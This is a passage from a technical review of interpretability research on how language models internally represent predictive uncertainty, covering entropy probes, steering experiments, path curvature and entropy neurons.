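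A single very large state is enough to bring matrix entropy close to zero. Let M be the squared length of the first state and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The paper proves that the leading direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, and for more if the other states partly line up with the first. For example, if a text has 1,000 tokens, the model has 768 dimensions, the first state has length 1,000 and every other state has length 1, the leading direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total and matrix entropy can't exceed about 0.015 nats. Without the first state, the others could be spread evenly over all 768 directions, which would give an entropy of 6.6 nats.

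Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. The first token's state no longer grew, the attention sinks disappeared, and matrix entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the large state in more than one stage, and the compression disappeared only when the researchers removed every stage.

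A linear probe uses the state at one position at a time, so a huge state at the first position doesn't reduce the information available at the others. Leaving that position out would hardly change the probe's score elsewhere. If one token causes most of the drop in matrix entropy, the drop is poor evidence for the paper's claim that the middle layers keep high-level context and discard redundant information, though the claim may still be true.

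The first token can also distort PCA. If the sample includes first positions, the leading component may mostly separate them from later ones. If GPT-2 small behaves like the models in this study, a probe direction orthogonal to the leading component could just mean that the probe isn't detecting first tokens.

### Do uncertainty readouts fall there too?

The available measurements don't suggest that narrow layers lose the uncertainty signal. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the compressed phase between roughly 20% and 85% of the network's depth. Carmichael's confidence-controlled score peaked between 61% and 81% of depth in twelve of the fifteen models discussed earlier. The two studies used different measures and mostly different models, and Carmichael's procedure disfavoured very late layers, but these peaks would be hard to explain if the signal were generally lost in the compressed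 phase.

Compression also doesn't explain why some models have low scores. Pythia 410M and Pythia 6.9B both have a compression valley, yet only the 410M model has a low confidence-controlled score.

Probes for other targets often do best in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear-probe accuracy on the science questions in ARC Easy was highest between 25% and 75% of the models' depth. In the same group of models, logit-lens predictions on Wikipedia text improved little before about half depth and improved most near the end. A layer can therefore be good for probing one property even though the unembedding can't yet produce good predictions from it.

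*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares dimension and decodability more directly, using probes that detect whether an answer is correct. Probes tended to perform better at layers with a lower intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many coordinates are needed to describe the set of states. The correlation between dimension and probe performance was −0.43, so dimension accounts for only 18% of the variation in performance. The paper attributes the rest to how the low-dimensional subspace is oriented relative to the boundary between correct and incorrect answers. Orientation clearly matters, but the model, the depth and the amount of data could also contribute, and the 18% figure can't separate their effects.

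### Low variance and lost information

Variance measures how far states are spread along a direction, and a model can change that without changing any prediction. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses whitening as an example. Whitening rescales the hidden states so that every direction has equal variance, and refitting the unembedding afterwards leaves the next-token distribution unchanged. If A is the matrix that whitens the state h entering the unembedding U, then

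(U A⁻¹)(A h) = U h.

The effective dimension rises to its maximum, but the logits stay the same. An unpenalised linear probe can make the same adjustment, so its score doesn't change either. The reverse operation could shrink an uncertainty signal's variance to a ten-thousandth of its original value, and the probe would still recover the signal by using a weight 100 times larger.

In practice, a signal can become too small to recover. A strong ridge penalty discourages the large weights needed to read a small signal, and noise from other sources may exceed it. Rounding can also erase it. In bf16, the values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so a change of 0.001 in a coordinate near 1 can disappear. PCA is more destructive because it removes a low-variance direction completely, even if a probe could have read it.

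## Whether the model uses the signals that probes read

A probe can recover a quantity that no later layer uses. Researchers test whether the model uses a signal by changing it during a forward pass and measuring the effect on the output.

### From reading a state to changing it

An intervention begins with an ordinary run, which gives the predictive entropy H at some position. The researcher then runs the model again on the same text but edits the hidden state at one layer, for example by adding a vector d multiplied by a strength α:

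h′ = h + αd.

The remaining layers process the edited state as usual and produce a new entropy H′. The effect of the edit is the change H′ − H, averaged over many texts. Adding a vector in this way is called steering. Ablation instead removes a component's contribution, often by holding a neuron at its average value.

The two-token example shows how a perfect probe can fail this test. Suppose the state contains both z and its absolute value, but the unembedding uses only z. If we ignore normalisation, changing the absolute-value coordinate from 4 to 0 raises the probe's prediction from 0.09 to 0.69 nats, while the true entropy stays at 0.09.

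The best direction for reading a signal may also differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose one coordinate contains an uncertainty signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. But states with a stronger signal differ on average only in the first coordinate. Steering along the probe's weights would also change the second, producing combinations of values that rarely occur in the model. If an intervention fails along either the probe's weights or the average difference, that doesn't rule out an effect along the other.

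A random edit of the same size controls for general disruption, as with compression. A null result also needs a control, ideally an edit at the same layers that is known to work. Without one, the researcher can't tell whether the model doesn't use the signal or the edit was ineffective.

### Entropy and surprise in Llama-3.1-70B

G. and Lindsey ran the most direct test of an entropy representation, using the ordered curves described earlier, one for entropy and one for surprisal (which they call surprise). They found similar curves for running averages of entropy over earlier or later tokens.

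An ordered curve is weaker evidence than a high probe score on held-out text. Averaging 10,000 states reduces independent noise a hundredfold, so a curve can look smooth even if the feature explains little of the variation between individual states.

To test the entropy curve, G. and Lindsey steered the chat version of the model towards each of 20 average states taken from its own responses. At layers 4 to 20, they applied 1.5 times the difference between each average state and the overall mean. The target entropies ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats, but the output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. The fitted slope of output entropy against target entropy was 0.011 on chat text and 0.035 on web text. It should be close to 1 if the model used this representation to set its uncertainty.

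Surprise gave a very different result. The researchers steered towards each average state at half its displacement, across layers 0 to 39. Steering towards high-surprise states raised the output entropy and towards low-surprise states lowered it. The entropy varied by roughly as many nats as the target surprise. This happened with curves from both the base model and the chat model. General disruption is an unlikely explanation, because it wouldn't normally move entropy up and down in line with the target surprise.

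The contrast between the two tests may partly reflect how the edits were made. The entropy edits stopped at layer 20, while the surprise edits continued through another 19 layers. If the model uses its entropy representation mainly after layer 20, later blocks could have overwritten the edit before it had any effect. On web text, the entropy test also used directions taken from chat responses, and G. and Lindsey's comparisons suggest that entropy lies along different directions there.

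The small effect of the entropy edits is also slightly puzzling. Surprising tokens tend to precede uncertain predictions, so the average high-entropy state should contain some of the surprise signal, and steering towards that state should have raised the output entropy at least a little. The results establish that the surprise curve affects entropy over a wide span of layers, but not whether an entropy edit at later layers would work.

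### How surprise affects the next prediction

The earlier experiment with appended tokens supports the same conclusion from the input side. For a token with surprise S, G. and Lindsey fitted the change in entropy as

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β.

Entropy is expected surprise, so S − H is how much more surprising the token was than expected. The sensitivity a was similar in all three conditions tested: the chat model in chat format, the chat model on web text, and the base model on web text. The intercept β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chat format, so in a chat, entropy falls even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

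Appending a different token changes the meaning of the text as well as its surprise, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of surprise. Steering is stronger evidence because the text stays the same. G. and Lindsey don't know how the surprise representation changes the output, and they tested steering only on Llama-3.1-70B.

They also found a behaviour that doesn't depend on these representations. They asked the chat model to answer a question and then judge whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Replacing the stored attention information for the user's message with that from a related prompt could reverse the verdict. Keeping only the part of this change in the span of the entropy and surprise curves left the verdict the same, while keeping only the rest reproduced the full effect. A signal can therefore affect how confidently a model predicts text without affecting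 what it reports about that text.

### Different directions for the model's own text

The curves from the base model on web text and the chat model on its own responses were nearly orthogonal. G. and Lindsey matched average states with the same entropy or surprise, and the cosine between their displacements from the mean averaged near zero across all 80 layers.

This comparison changes the model, the format and the source of the text at once, so the researchers ran a control with one chat model and one format. The model processed multi-turn conversations in which the assistant's turns were either its own or replacements written by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The two sets of curves were nearly as misaligned as in the original comparison, so the difference does not require a change of model or format.

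Another comparison supports this interpretation. When the base and chat models processed the same web text, their layer-21 curves were fairly well aligned, with cosines between 0.33 and 0.74 for all but one of the eight features. Chat training alone evidently doesn't rotate most of these representations very far. But Qwen's replies probably differ from Llama's in style, quality and predictability, so the control doesn't prove that the model's recognition of its own writing causes the rotation.

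The main text and the appendix both report that the curves change direction, but it is less clear how much of their shape they keep. Centred kernel alignment, a measure that ignores rotation and equals 1 for identical shapes, is 0.2 to 0.5 in the main text but at least 0.79 in the appendix for six of the eight features at layer 21.

A probe trained on web text may miss an entropy signal in the model's own responses if the signal varies along different directions there. A low score on those responses wouldn't mean that the signal had disappeared, and refitting the probe on chat responses could recover it.

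### A similar null result in agents

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also found a gap between reading and steering. A nonlinear readout of up to 12 tokens at the end of an agent's reasoning predicted how concentrated its choice of action was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Adding a direction associated with a particular action controlled the choice no better than adding a random direction of the same length.

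This parallel is loose, because the readout predicts the entropy of a choice between actions rather than of the next token, and the steering direction represented an action rather than the readout's estimate of uncertainty. The paper also warns that its null results don't show that the representation is causally irrelevant, because the tests covered only some layers and directions and no steering direction is known to work on that model. G. and Lindsey's test is stronger in this respect, since surprise steering did work on the same model, although over a different range of layers.

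### Bending the path of hidden states

King and colleagues tested a geometric property instead of a direction that stays the same for every text. At a given layer, the hidden states of successive tokens form a path. The step from token k to token k+1 is

v(k) = x(k+1) − x(k),

where x(k) is the state at token k. Curvature is the angle between one step and the next. It is zero if the path goes straight on and 90 degrees if it makes a right-angled turn. The predictor of entropy is the average of the three most recent angles.

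The correlation between curvature and entropy peaks at about 0.15 in the middle layers, so curvature explains only about 2% of the variance in entropy. In GPT-2 XL, the peak was close to layer 23 of 48, where the paths were straightest on average. In Pythia-2.8B, the other model tested, the correlation rose sharply about 0.7% of the way through training, at the same time as the paths in the early and middle layers became much straighter.

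The researchers then edited single states at layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of Pythia-2.8B. Each edit was a fifth as long as the distance from the original state to the next token's state. For each token, they made 300 edits from each of five families and correlated the changes in curvature with the changes in entropy.

| Directions of the edits | Reliable relation between curvature and entropy |
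|---|---|
| Anywhere in the full space | No |
| A random two-dimensional subspace | No |
| The two directions along which states vary most | No |
| The two main directions of the text's own steps | Yes |
| The plane of the two most recent steps | Yes, the strongest |

King and colleagues conclude that entropy depends on curvature along the path and is robust to curvature changes in other directions, but the second claim doesn't follow from the correlations. Only movement within the plane of the last two steps changes the final bend much, while entropy can respond to movement in any direction. Suppose entropy responds equally to all 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL's state, one of which is the direction that increases the bend. Edits in the full space would then give a correlation of 1/√1,600, or 0.025, while edits confined to the plane would give 1/√2, or 0.71. Entropy would rise by the same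 amount per degree of bend in both cases.

King and colleagues reweighted the edits so that the families had similar-sized changes in curvature. This doesn't remove the extra variation in entropy, but comparing slopes instead of correlations would.

The positive result within the plane still suggests that moving a state in the direction that increases the bend raises entropy on average. If that direction had no consistent relation to entropy, positive and negative correlations at different tokens would cancel out. Later layers don't necessarily compute the angle, though, since they could be responding to the state's new position for some other reason.

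The effect also depends on depth. In Pythia's late layers, edits in the plane gave a negative correlation. This probably reflects general damage to the prediction, because these edits also scrambled the model's ranking of tokens, which edits at middle layers mostly preserved.

### Training models with straighter paths

King and colleagues also changed curvature through training. They trained 12-layer models with the GPT-2 small design from scratch on 100 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. One version had an extra penalty on the average angle at layers 7 and 8, a second had a reward for larger angles, and a third had neither. They trained each version from three random seeds.

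The penalty straightened the middle layers' paths and the reward bent them. Validation losses were similar across the models. Models with straighter paths had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets, and models with more strongly bent paths had higher entropy on two of them.

These effects are small, and the researchers scored only sentences whose curvature rose under the reward and fell under the penalty, so the average effect on all text could differ. Adding a training objective can also change much in a network besides its curvature, so it is a less precise intervention than editing a state.

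Lower entropy at the same loss isn't necessarily an improvement. A well-trained model's average entropy should roughly equal its average loss, so lowering only the entropy makes the model overconfident unless it was too uncertain to begin with. King and colleagues leave open the effect on calibration (how well probabilities match actual frequencies).

### Neurons that change the scale of the logits

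The best-understood mechanism involves neurons in the last layer. A neuron is one of the numbers between the two matrices of a feed-forward block. The block multiplies each neuron by its own output vector, taken from the second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers noticed that some last-layer neurons have large output vectors but little apparent effect on particular tokens, and one group named them entropy neurons.

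Stolfo and colleagues worked out in 2024 how entropy neurons operate. They ranked the directions of GPT-2 small's hidden state by how strongly each affects the logits through the unembedding. The effect drops almost to zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to the directions after that point. This output lengthens the hidden state, so normalisation shrinks all the logits, which usually raises the entropy.

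To test this, the researchers set each neuron to its average value and measured the absolute change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

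Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Training with dropout may partly explain the difference. Of two versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had a more distinct set of directions that the unembedding barely reads.

### From repeated text to higher entropy

Repeated text provides the clearest example of these neurons in use. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the same sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row. The model can predict most of the second copy from the first, so its entropy drops. When the researchers stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average on the first copy, the entropy dropped by up to a further 70%, so the neuron normally reduces the model's confidence in the repetition. Restricting some of the other entropy neurons slightly raised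 the entropy, so these neurons don't all push entropy in the same direction.

The researchers also traced this neuron's activity to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When they forced three such heads, in the model's sixth and seventh layers, to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activity fell close to its level during the first pass. This shows that information from the middle of the network can affect output entropy. But that information concerns repetition, and the experiment doesn't show that an entropy probe at those layers reads the same signal.

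This neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron limited the loss when something else followed.

### Later tests of entropy neurons

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the same mechanism by removing the step it relies on. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation layer of the GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the models to restore their performance. Ablating each of the top three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

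Much of this follows from the design. A neuron that writes to directions that the unembedding barely reads can't affect the output once the length of the residual stream vector no longer matters. Fine-tuning could have given these neurons a new role, but apparently it didn't.

Average entropy also fell, from 2.86 in the original model to 2.53 without normalisation, and the model became overconfident. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the explanation. Fine-tuning may also contribute, since the neurons' effect also weakened in a control model fine-tuned with its normalisation intact.

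Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why chat training changes a model's confidence. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and chat versions of Llama and Mistral models and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, which rules out the explanation that chat training creates a new set. The same neurons could still differ in how active they are in a chat, and comparing which neurons qualify wouldn't reveal that.

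Entropy neurons may also do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied cases where a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. Ablating entropy neurons made models switch between the prompt's answer and the learned one more often than ablating a random set of neurons typically did, based on 100 such sets. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor can't change which token ranks first, so rescaling alone is unlikely to explain the switches. But entropy neurons have unusually large output vectors, so ablating them could have a larger effect than ablating random neurons, whatever their function.

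### Falling back on common tokens

A model can also become less certain by shifting its predictions towards the unigram distribution, which is how often each token occurs regardless of context. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's predictions are closer to this distribution when their entropy is higher. They also identified last-layer neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency.

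For five of these token-frequency neurons, the researchers measured the change in loss after ablation, with and without holding the logits fixed along the frequency direction. The effect was considerably smaller with the logits fixed, so these neurons act largely through that direction. One of them moves predictions closer to the general distribution by making common tokens less likely, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

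An informal experiment described in a forum post found a similar fallback in the residual stream. The author trained a model about the size of GPT-2 small, with no bias in its output layer, for 600 steps. Three of the 768 coordinates came to encode the token frequencies. A state that used only the best-fitting combination of coordinates reproduced the frequencies with a loss of 7.73 nats. The minimum was 7.66 nats, and a uniform guess would give 10.8. About half of this state's magnitude was in one coordinate and a quarter in each of the other two.

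The author traced the main coordinate to an extreme starting value in the embedding of "the", which training then amplified. Because normalisation fixes the length of the state, a larger value there leaves less of that length for evidence about specific tokens. A linear probe could presumably use such a coordinate as a sign of uncertainty. But the author mainly observed weights and activations and didn't change the coordinates while the model processed text, so their causal role is a reasonable guess from the output matrix. The result may also depend on the missing bias, since a bias would give the model a simpler way to store token frequencies.

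### Causal signals and readable signals

| Signal | Intervention | Causal support for an effect on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy neurons | Ablation, with normalisation intact, fixed or removed | Strong in GPT-2, weaker in Pythia and Gemma |
| Token-frequency neurons | Ablation, with the frequency direction free or fixed | Good, mainly from one study |
| Surprise of the token just read | Steering at layers 0 to 39 | Good, but in one model and with no known mechanism |
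| Curvature of the path | Edits to single states, and training | Moderate for movement along the path, weak for curvature itself |
| Entropy of the coming prediction | Steering at layers 4 to 20 | Almost none at the layers tested |
| Three token-frequency coordinates | None | Untested |

Among the signals that researchers have tried to change, there is therefore the least evidence that the model uses the one most similar to an entropy probe's target. The evidence for surprise is much stronger, but surprise describes the previous prediction. The neurons' effects are also well supported, but these neurons act in the last layer, so they can't explain why a probe can read uncertainty halfway through the network.

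None of these interventions tests the direction of Carmichael's probe or the principal component that correlates with entropy in GPT-2 small, so the evidence so far shows only that both can be decoded.
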